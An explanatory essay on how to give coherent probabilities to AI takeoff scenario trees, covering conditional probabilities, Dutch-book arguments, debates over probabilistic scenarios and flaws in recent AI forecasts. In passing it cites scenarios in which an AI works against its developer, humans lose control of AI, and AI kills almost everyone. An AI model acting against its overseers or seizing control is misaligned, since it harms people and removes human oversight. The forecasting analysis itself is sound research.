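# Assigning coherent probabilities to AI takeoff scenarios whose branches share causes

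## What a takeoff scenario tree is and what its probabilities must satisfy

A takeoff scenario tree is a diagram of alternative ways artificial intelligence (AI) could advance from its present abilities to far greater ones, with a probability for each. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. The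 two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently when AI improves inside a laboratory before anyone outside uses the new systems.

Researchers divide along similar lines on the speed of takeoff. Some expect a gradual takeoff, with each improvement in use and visible before the next large one. Others expect AI to take over AI research and make years of progress in months or weeks. Still others think that hardware, data or diminishing returns will slow progress, so that superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research. Any of these views becomes a scenario when events and dates are added to it. A scenario describes one way the future could go, either as a story or as a set of outcomes.

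A scenario tree shows where several scenarios diverge. Each fork is an uncertain question, each branch is one possible answer, and each full path from root to tip is one scenario. For example, one fork could be how long AI would take to get from fully automating a lab's coding work to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three. His forecast gives three branches: under a year (0.30), one to three years (0.30), and longer or never (0.40).

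Such trees combine scenario writing with branching diagrams that show probabilities. Herman Kahn developed scenario writing for the American military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell later made it a business planning tool, mostly to prepare for several futures at once. The diagrams come from engineering, where British nuclear designers in the late 1960s and an American reactor safety study in the 1970s traced what could follow from one initial fault, safeguard by safeguard, and multiplied the probabilities along each path.

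*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) similarly splits one outcome, a catastrophe soon after the arrival of superintelligence, into a chain of six links: (1) a superintelligent system exists; (2) it has the knowledge it needs or lacks it; (3) if it lacks the knowledge, it gains it quickly or slowly; (4) it turns knowledge into control over the world quickly or slowly; (5) knowledge and control together make a catastrophe possible; and (6) misuse of that power comes quickly, eventually or never. Two routes lead to the fast catastrophe. The system either already has the knowledge or gains it quickly, and then both control and misuse follow quickly. Luuk doubts the second route wherever the missing knowledge requires physical experiments, which take time however intelligent the system is. To turn this logical chain into a scenario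 tree, someone would have to assign a probability to each link, multiply along each route and add the two results.

### Three events and a small tree

An invented example is easier to check than a real forecast. Take three events, each with a set date by which it either has or has not happened:

- A: AI can replace the best human AI researchers.
- B: a leading lab's algorithms, the methods by which it trains and runs its AI, improve at five times the 2026 pace.
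- C: the best downloadable model, one that anyone can copy and run, is within six months of the best closed one, which its owner keeps on its own machines.

A forecaster gives events A, B and C marginal probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. A marginal probability is the probability of an event with nothing else assumed.

Event A closely resembles the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters think it will likely come in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of that a little under 50%. He also observes that people who argue about timelines often have different milestones in mind: an ability, an effect on the world,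 or the moment after which human decisions no longer matter. Nobody can tell whether two forecasts of A disagree unless both use the same milestone and date.

The forecaster needs more than the two marginals to draw the tree for A and B. The fork for B appears twice, once on the branch where A happens and once on the branch where it does not, and B's probability may differ between them. Suppose the forecaster gives B a probability of 0.5 if A happens and 0.25 if it does not. These are conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one event assuming another has or has not happened. They are written P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B|not A) = 0.25.

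```
A by its date?
├── yes (0.60)
│     └── B by its date?
│           ├── yes (0.50)    A and B            0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30
│           └── no  (0.50)    A, not B           0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30
└── no  (0.40)
      └── B by its date?
            ├── yes (0.25)    B, not A           0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10
            └── no  (0.75)    neither            0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30
```

The number at each tip is a joint probability, the probability that all the outcomes along that path occur. It comes from the multiplication rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). The four joint probabilities sum to 1, as they must, because exactly one of the paths will occur. B happens on two of the paths, so its marginal probability is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, which matches the forecaster's initial figure. If these had summed to 0.45, the forecaster would have had to change the marginal or one of the conditionals.

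Adding C puts another fork at each of the four tips, which gives the tree eight paths. The forecaster must then supply four more conditional probabilities, one for C after each combination of A and B. The marginal of 0.5 for C fixes only their weighted average. A tree of n yes-or-no questions needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is 7 for three questions and 1,023 for ten, and few people have thought through that many probabilities about AI.

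### Dependence between events

Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Their joint probability equals the product of their marginals exactly when they are independent. Here that product would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the tree gives A and B together a probability of 0.30, so they are dependent. Multiplying along a path treats the steps as independent only if the forecaster multiplies marginals, although people sometimes object to scenario trees as if it always did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an example of the correct procedure. It separates the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the probability of avoiding permanent ruin given that catastrophe, and notes that the resulting formula follows from the multiplication rule without assuming independence.

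Conditional independence is a weaker relation. Two events are conditionally independent given a third fact if, once we know that fact, learning whether one event happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose two strangers in the same city decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. If we can't see the sky and we see one of them with an umbrella, we should raise our probability that the other has one too. But if we already know whether it is raining, seeing the first stranger's umbrella doesn't change that probability. In symbols, P(B|A and X) = P(B|X), where A and B are the events that the first and second strangers carry umbrellas, and X is the weather. The equation has to hold whether it is raining or dry.

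Published forecasts often give conditional probabilities that readers can mistake for marginal ones. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Anyone who copies that number to the root of a scenario tree assumes that no slowdown will occur. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose outcome A has probability 0.7 without a slowdown and 0.1 with one, and a slowdown has probability 0.2. The marginal probability of A is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. This is 0.12 lower than the 0.7 that assumes no slowdown, and the gap grows with the chance that governments or labs slow development.

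### Why incoherence costs money

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the three basic rules of probability: every probability is from 0 to 1; whatever is certain has probability 1; and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The usual argument for obeying these rules is based on betting and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "coherent" in 1937.

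A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who holds P(A) = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.5 will pay 0.60 for a ticket on A and 0.50 for a ticket on not-A, or 1.10 in all. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so the buyer loses 0.10 however AI develops. If the two probabilities summed to 0.9, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from this person, who would collect 0.90 and owe 1. Small errors also guarantee a loss. A supplement on the same arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51, for which the buyer pays $1.02 to get back $1.

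Incoherent probabilities in a scenario tree are harder to spot than probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for an event and its opposite. Suppose a forecaster holds P(A) = 0.6 and P(B|A) = 0.5, but elsewhere in the same document gives "A and B" a probability of 0.24, having multiplied P(A) by P(B). Each number looks reasonable by itself. A bet on a conditional probability is refunded if the condition fails, so a ticket on B given A costs 0.50 and pays 1 if both happen, nothing if A happens without B, and 0.50 if A doesn't happen. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, all of the following trades are fair.

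| The forecaster's trade | A and B | A, not B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on B given A for 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Sells a ticket on "A and B" for 0.24 | −0.76 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Buys half a ticket on A for 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The loss of 0.06 is exactly the gap between 0.24 and the 0.30 that the multiplication rule demands.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains the general theorem that whenever betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Two mathematicians independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the rules, no finite set of ordinary bets guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the argument would give no reason to prefer coherent numbers, since they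 might also allow a guaranteed loss.

How much this establishes is disputed. The loss is certain only if someone places and settles the bets, and a person with incoherent probabilities can decline to bet. A bookmaker could also take the wrong side of the bets and hand that person a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this possibility to build a mirror-image "Czech book" argument, which leads to the absurd conclusion that people ought to break the rules of probability. He then showed that the original argument survives if people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Most takeoff forecasters will never bet with a bookmaker, so the older reading, shared by Ramsey and de Finetti, that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency suits them better. The forecaster in the table has given two answers, 0.24 and 0.30, to the same question, and anyone who uses the forecast to plan will plan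 differently depending on which answer they read.

### Coherence, accuracy and cause

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.99 and not-A a probability of 0.01 is coherent, even if A turns out to be false. The rules of probability only restrict how the numbers fit together, so two forecasters can both be coherent and still disagree, as Lifland and colleagues do with thezvi about 2027. Checking their sums can't show which forecast is more accurate.

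Forecasts from simulations are almost automatically coherent, but their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran a model of AI research many times with randomly drawn assumptions. Progress accelerated by itself, with no additional computing power or human labour, in 49% of the draws. The two probabilities, 49% and 51%, must sum to 1 because every draw either shows this acceleration or doesn't. The assumption that matters most to the estimate is how quickly AI research gets more output from the same computing power, which alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

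Forecasts from simulations can also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published model-based forecasts less than three months before their November 2026 update. Even the most aggressive forecast gave a probability below 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by the time of the update. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published estimates for the AI company Anthropic that implied a factor of 1.7, by Lifland and colleagues' calculation. Events with a 4% probability happen about once in 25 tries, so one surprise doesn't prove a model wrong, but it led Lifland and colleagues to look for errors in theirs. A fair test would need many forecasts with known outcomes, to check whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. This property is called calibration, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks the resolved forecasts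 to measure it.

The tree also doesn't show what causes what. B is twice as probable with A as without it, which could be because AI researchers speed up the algorithms. But the same four joint probabilities fit a tree with B at the root, where B has a probability of 0.4, and A has a probability of 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 if B happens and 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 if it does not. Better algorithms could therefore bring about the AI researchers, or something else could cause both. The causal explanation doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to know how probable each scenario is, but it matters a lot to a government that is considering blocking A to prevent B. If A causes B and nothing else links them, blocking A lowers the probability of B to 0.25. If B causes A, or a third factor causes both, the probability of B may stay at 0.4.

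That third factor is the main difficulty in giving probabilities to takeoff scenarios, because branches that look separate may share a cause that the tree doesn't show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that its own probability branches are mutually exclusive but the causal mechanisms behind them may interact. In the example, A, B and C seem to call for three different specialists, in AI research, algorithms and the market for downloadable models, but the supply of computing power could plausibly affect all three events. A forecaster who asks each specialist separately may collect three sensible marginal probabilities but no estimate of how the events depend on one another. The resulting tree can be fully coherent and still be badly wrong about how often the events occur together.

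## Deciding whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A forecaster can avoid incoherent probabilities by giving none, as many professional scenario writers do. They describe several futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. Others add rough likelihoods, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", or give numbers, as in the tree for A and B. Business planners have argued about this choice since the 1970s, and climate scientists had much the same argument in the early 2000s.

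### Shell's objections

Herman Kahn saw no use for probabilities in his war scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that two companies that adopted his method disagreed about this. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market, while Pierre Wack's team at Shell refused to do so for the oil market. Wilson later stopped using probabilities, and most scenario planners followed Shell.

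Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will resemble today. They work for years and then fail when a major change comes, which is when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack also thought that putting numbers on an obvious uncertainty gave managers nothing to act on. Managers who are given two scenarios, with oil at $20 and $40 a barrel, learn only that the price is uncertain. Shell's managers already knew how to handle risk, since they regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling, but they didn't understand what would drive the oil market.

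These are good arguments against relying on a single forecast but weaker ones against assigning probabilities. A forecaster in 1981 could have expected growth and still given a recession a probability of 0.2. Wack's team also relied on likelihoods. In 1972 it presented a family of scenarios in which oil became scarce and prices rose sharply, and Wack called this the most likely outcome. The team expected the disruption in 1975, but it came in autumn 1973.

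To challenge managers who expected business as usual, the team also described a "three-miracles" scenario, which set out what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. One of the miracles was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding enough oil, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. With three provinces and independent discoveries, the joint probability would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A shared cause, such as a new exploration technique that worked everywhere, would make it larger. Wack reports that the scenario's improbability made managers see how disruptive the coming change would be, so a judgment about joint probability helped to persuade them.

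Other objections Millett lists are that probabilities look more precise than they are, that managers may prepare only for the "most likely" scenario, and that teams that agree on which scenarios are plausible rarely agree on their probabilities. Planners who reject numbers often advise treating all scenarios as equally likely, which is also a probability judgment. Each of four scenarios then gets 0.25, and if someone splits one of them in two, each of the five gets 0.20, although nothing in the world has changed.

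Millett replies that teams don't treat scenarios equally anyway. They drift towards the ones they like, and having to give probabilities makes them examine the others and explain their reasons. His evidence is his experience of more than 100 projects, mostly with methods that calculate scenario probabilities. He managed the development of some of the software. He doesn't compare companies that used probabilities with companies that didn't. He recommends using probabilities if there is enough time and money and if the team and its managers are comfortable with them.

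### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions to 2100 without assigning a probability to any of them. The IPCC's *Scenarios* explains that the distant future is too indeterminate for anyone to assign probabilities rigorously, so policymakers need several baselines. The developers called the six main scenarios "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

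The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises both sides of the debate over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider and others argued that experts should supply them, because decision-makers would otherwise invent their own without the established techniques for controlling bias. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped develop the scenarios, argued in 2001 that the uncertainty was too deep. When researchers dispute the models, their input values and how the parts interact, probabilities elicited from experts may misrepresent what anyone knows.

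Schneider was right that users would supply their own probabilities. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, found that many simply assumed the ones they needed. Some counted scenarios, and others spread the probability evenly over the whole range of emissions.

Schneider (2003) showed the US Senate why the missing probabilities mattered. He took the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a published probability distribution for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and combined each with two emissions scenarios. He set 3.5°C of warming as the threshold for danger. With heavy use of fossil fuels, the 50th and 90th percentile values both led to warming above the threshold before 2100, so the probability of crossing it was at least 50%. With rapid progress in clean technology, only the 90th percentile value did, which implies a probability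 between 10% and 50%. These probabilities are conditional on the emissions scenario, and nobody could combine them into an overall probability of crossing the threshold because the scenarios had no probabilities of their own. A takeoff forecast has the same gap if it gives the chance of a catastrophe after a fast takeoff and after a slow one, but not the chance that takeoff is fast.

The argument from deep uncertainty is harder to answer. *Global-Change Scenarios* recommends that forecasters who know less should widen their ranges rather than refuse to give any, but concedes that the ranges may become too wide to be useful. It adds that forecasters routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, but either don't make them for technological innovation or don't make them well. Takeoff is largely a question about technological innovation, so this difficulty matters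 more for AI than for climate. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, goes further and argues that subjective probabilities share well-known drawbacks of frequency-based ones. The lack of resolved AI forecasts makes this argument difficult to refute and is a good reason to give takeoff probabilities as ranges.

Publishing a probability can also change the outcome. A government that reads of a 70% chance of a fast takeoff might slow AI development, making the forecast wrong. *Global-Change Scenarios* considers this a serious problem only when readers have strong influence over the outcome, and points out that scenarios without probabilities can affect behaviour too. A few governments and companies have such influence over AI. Forecasters can deal with much of the problem by stating their policy assumptions, as Lifland and colleagues do when they assume no substantial deliberate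 slowdown.

### One story and a class of stories

A detailed story about takeoff has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. Suppose it contains 20 details, such as which company is ahead and how Congress reacts, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. Adding a detail cannot raise that probability, even though it may make the story more convincing.

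*Global-Change Scenarios* accepts this point but gives two reasons why a scenario can still have a useful probability. One is that a story can represent a "thick slice" of futures, meaning all those that resemble it more than they resemble the other scenarios. A story in which superintelligence arrives seven months after AI fully automates a lab's coding work can represent every future in which the gap is less than a year, and Lifland's 30% applies to all of those futures.

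The other reason is that the answers to a few underlying questions may determine most of the details. If each of the 20 details has a probability of 0.99 given a particular answer to one such question, then all of them hold with a probability of about 0.82 given that answer, so the story is nearly as probable as the answer itself. But scenario writers often can't check whether the details are so closely linked.

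*Global-Change Scenarios* therefore favours probabilities most for scenarios about one measurable quantity and least for complex narratives. It also finds probabilities more valuable when there are many different kinds of readers, because the developers can't discuss the scenarios with each of them. A published forecast of how long takeoff will last meets both conditions.

### What recent AI exercises did

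In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and they conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four. However, they report that the experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to match the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. This is a rough likelihood judgment, although the experts had low confidence and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

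The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios. Progress slows in two, continues in two, and takes off in one. The office treats their likelihood as out of scope because it wants departments to use the scenarios to test policies. It distinguishes uncertainty from risk and holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty. Its findings still include judgments about likelihood. For example, it expects AI capabilities to keep increasing and a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most advanced AI.

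Readers who treat the scenarios as equally likely will get a probability of 0.25 for the fastest trajectory from the OECD paper and 0.20 from the British one. Neither number reflects any evidence about AI. For the first British set, in 2023, analysts combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office used the same method for the 2026 set, so the number of scenarios in which AI takes off is not evidence of how likely takeoff is.

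Scenarios without probabilities are also harder to update. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, including an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling every seven months. The Government Office for Science reports that this length grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. This faster growth should lower the probability that progress stalls by 2030, but the OECD paper gives readers no starting probability to revise.

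In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments should plan for even if they think it unlikely. They report other people's forecasts, such as a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but endorse none. Their advice helps a government decide what to prepare for, but not how to divide a limited budget. They observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether an action would change that probability, and they want forecasters to answer conditional questions about different policies, which would require more probabilities. Some surveys already ask people for probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid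 AI progress.

### When a decision needs numbers

The simplest test is whether any reasonable probabilities would change the decision. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposes starting with the available options. Analysts try each option in many scenarios and find where the most promising one fails. They then calculate how likely those failures would have to be before another option became better. In one climate study, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the probabilities of severe climate damage and high climate variability. Most other uncertainties hardly affected it.

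Scenarios don't need probabilities when the purpose is to find a plan's weak points, or when one option does at least as well as the others in every scenario. A ministry can test whether its unemployment system could cope with a fast takeoff without knowing how likely one is. It does need a wide enough range of scenarios, since a plan can look safe only because nobody included the scenario in which it fails.

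Numerical probabilities matter when an option is expensive and pays off in only some scenarios. Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on defences that would save it $10 billion if takeoff lasts less than a year, and nothing otherwise. The spending pays for itself on average if the probability of such a takeoff is above 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If two forecasters say 0.3 and 0.6, both estimates justify the spending, so a rough range is enough. If they say 0.1 and 0.3, the decision depends on who is right, and better estimates are worth funding. Verbal likelihoods are less useful, especially for a chain of events. If "likely" covers anything from 0.6 to 0.9, a likely step followed by another that is likely given the first has a joint probability anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81.

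A government also needs probabilities to set triggers, the observations that would make it change its plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completes several-week software projects by itself, or AI automates more than half of AI research. How much either should change the plan depends on how likely it would be without a fast takeoff. Suppose the government gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.15, too low to justify the $2 billion, and the trigger has a probability of 0.9 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.3 if not. Seeing the trigger raises the probability of a fast takeoff to (0.15 × 0.9) ÷ (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3), or about 0.35, and the government should spend the money. But if the trigger has a probability of 0.8 even without a fast takeoff, seeing it raises the probability of one only to about 0.17, and the government should keep waiting.

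## Defining branches that exclude one another and cover every case

The government with $2 billion to spend could use a probability because its question, whether takeoff will last less than a year, had a definite answer. Most takeoff scenarios are stories, and two stories can both turn out partly true or both turn out false. Branches can have probabilities that sum to 1 only if exactly one of them must happen, so they have to exclude one another and cover every case.

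To turn stories into branches that exclude one another and cover every case, the forecaster names the uncertain questions on which the stories differ, sets a threshold and a date for each answer, removes combinations of answers that cannot occur, groups the remaining combinations into branches, and adds a branch for any case the groups miss.

### Questions, thresholds and dates

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures. They are a stall in progress, dominance by a few American companies, diplomacy, an arms race between the United States and China, and a takeoff in which AI improves itself. The team built them by morphological analysis, which combines possible values of each uncertain factor. The UK Government Office for Science also used this method.

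The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, cut them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Automated AI research counts as "yes" if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Powerful open models count if someone has published the weights (learned numbers) of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An international agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most advanced AI. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

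Some of these thresholds are easier to apply than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a model's weights, but researchers could argue for years over whether a method "robustly ensures" that AI systems share their developer's goals. None of the nine questions has a deadline, so a "no" never becomes final. Adding "by the end of 2030" to each would fix this.

The team chose factors that were as causally independent as possible. It therefore left out chip shortages, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan, which it classed as "upstream" causes. This makes the nine questions more distinct, but it also removes the causes that could change several answers at once. For example, the team says that losing Taiwan's chip factories would hold back AI development and make an arms race more likely.

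### Which combinations to strike out

A combination should have a probability of zero only if it contradicts itself. One of the team's four published rules comes close to this standard. It removes futures that have no international agreement and in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The two conditions about leads conflict if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, because an American company that trails is also "less than a year ahead". The team's explanation of the rule also contradicts its own definition by describing the narrow American lead as one of at least a year.

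The other three rules remove futures that could happen:

- The team considers an arms race without automated AI research unrealistic. In a scenario tree, this combination should get a small probability instead of none.
- It drops futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align advanced AI, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. But this may be exactly what happens if progress stalls.
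- It drops powerful open models that cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because policymakers have more to learn from misuse.

The four rules, applied strictly, leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Spreading a total probability of 1 over those 210 would mean treating harmless open models as impossible. The team considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there.

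### Grouping the rest

Özcan and colleagues sorted the surviving combinations into about ten groups, then revised them after consulting 20 experts. They ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings. Their report, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, presents the scenarios as differing on two dimensions: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. Two dimensions with two values each make four branches, so the five scenarios cannot match them one to one. The team acknowledges that it hasn't defined the dimensions precisely.

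Each scenario also combines several assumptions. "The Plateau", in which progress stalls, assumes that developers run out of good training data, AI agents stay unreliable, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. A future in which the first three happen but investment remains plentiful doesn't clearly fit any of the scenarios.

The scenario's two endings diverge in 2027, when a leading company trains a model with five times the computing power of any public model. In "A Bright Winter" the new model is only slightly better. In "Decentralised Mayhem" it is much better. A rival soon releases an open model that is nearly as good, outsiders remove the safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Neither ending covers a future in which the training run succeeds and the safeguards hold, so a forecaster who gives the first ending a probability of 0.6 cannot simply give the second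 0.4.

Three questions adapted from this project are enough to define a small set of branches that covers every case. Will AI have sped up AI research at least threefold at any company by the end of 2030? Will a binding international agreement be in force by then? Will superintelligence arrive within a year of the speed-up?

| Branch | Threefold speed-up by end of 2030 | Agreement by end of 2030 | Superintelligence within a year of the speed-up |
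|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No early automation | No | Either | Does not apply |
| 2. Automation under an agreement | Yes | Yes | Either |
| 3. Fast, without an agreement | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Slower or never, without an agreement | Yes | No | No |

Exactly one of these branches must happen. They need no separate branch for leftover cases, because each "no" includes everything that falls short of "yes". Branch 4, for example, includes futures in which war halts AI development after the speed-up. Branches defined by type, such as "arms race" and "diplomacy", need another branch for futures that fit neither type and a rule for assigning futures that fit both.

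### What a fork in a story stands for

Some published AI stories contain a fork, which makes them look like scenario trees. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company whose most advanced AI appears to be working against it. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using the AI. In one ending, the company races on, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, the company builds a safer AI, and humans stay in control.

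The fork could stand for the committee's vote or for what happens to humanity. These are different events, because a vote to slow down could still end in disaster and a company that raced on could be lucky. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that even in the slowdown ending the company could not be very confident that things would go well. Suppose a forecaster gives the slowdown a probability of 0.4, and human control a probability of 0.3 after a slowdown and 0.1 after a race.

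| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 (told) | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 (not told) |
| Race | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 (not told) | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (told) |

With these invented numbers, the two endings have a combined probability of 0.66, and the futures the story leaves out have the remaining 0.34.

*AI 2027* gives no odds for the fork between its race and slowdown endings, though its writers consider the race more likely. They wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation, and then looked for a more hopeful one from the same point. Lifland says they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. The slowdown ending therefore describes how things could go well without estimating how likely that is. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research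 Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Even if this is right, a vote to slow down could still be likely, but slowing down would rarely end so well.

A forecaster can give odds for a future of this kind if it is defined broadly. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of 5–20% for "Plan A", an international arrangement in which each country regulates its own AI companies and the other countries can check what those companies are doing. The estimate covers Plan A "or something like it", which leaves open how similar an arrangement has to be.

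*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by Romeo Dean, another of the AI 2027 writers, splits into two versions according to the speed of takeoff. AI fully automates coding at the leading companies in January 2033. In the fast version, a new kind of algorithm leads to superintelligence by the end of that summer. In the slow version, AI learns from its work in the wider economy, and superintelligence arrives in June 2035. This split is easier to turn into branches because it depends on a quantity, the time from automated coding to superintelligence.

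Dean gives no odds for it, but he advises other scenario writers to write one story for their 30th percentile takeoff speed and another for their 70th. This suggests a way to assign probabilities. Each percentile is a single speed, so a branch needs a range of speeds around it. Splitting the full range of speeds at the median gives two branches, each with a probability of 0.5. Splitting it at the 30th and 70th percentiles instead gives three branches, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

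Those probabilities apply only to the speed. In Dean's fast branch, the United States wins the race but loses control of its AI. In the slow branch, China wins and keeps control. Speed, winner and control make eight combinations, and the story covers two of them. Dean says in a note that he thinks the three are linked, because a fast takeoff favours the country that starts with more computing power and leaves less time to make AI safe, while a slow one gives China time to use its robots and factories. He doesn't think China is inherently better at controlling AI. The 0.5 for a slow takeoff is therefore an upper limit on the probability that takeoff is slow, China wins and its AI stays under control.

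### A share of votes is not a probability

Someone also has to decide which branch has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported these predicted shares as probabilities, saying the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

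The three numbers are predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities, even though they sum to 100%. The Pew Research Center illustrates the difference with an election in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have an 87% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows what this does to the panel's answers. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a probability of 0.23. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it if not. Her average expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, even though she doesn't expect the share to be anywhere near 36% in either case. Her best answer also depends on the scoring. The panel's rule penalises the square of the error, which makes 36% the best answer. If it penalised the plain size of the error, she should say 20%, the more likely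 of the two results.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find an expert's probability of rapid progress from her answer. If another expert with the same view of the panel answers 23%, her probability is (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.04. If an expert gives the same answer but expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 5% if not, her probability is about 0.33. The 23% can be read directly as the probability of rapid progress only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

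Many experts probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the three scenarios, and one superforecaster (a forecaster with a documented record of exceptional accuracy) admitted to misreading it. Nobody can tell which answers are vote shares and which are probabilities.

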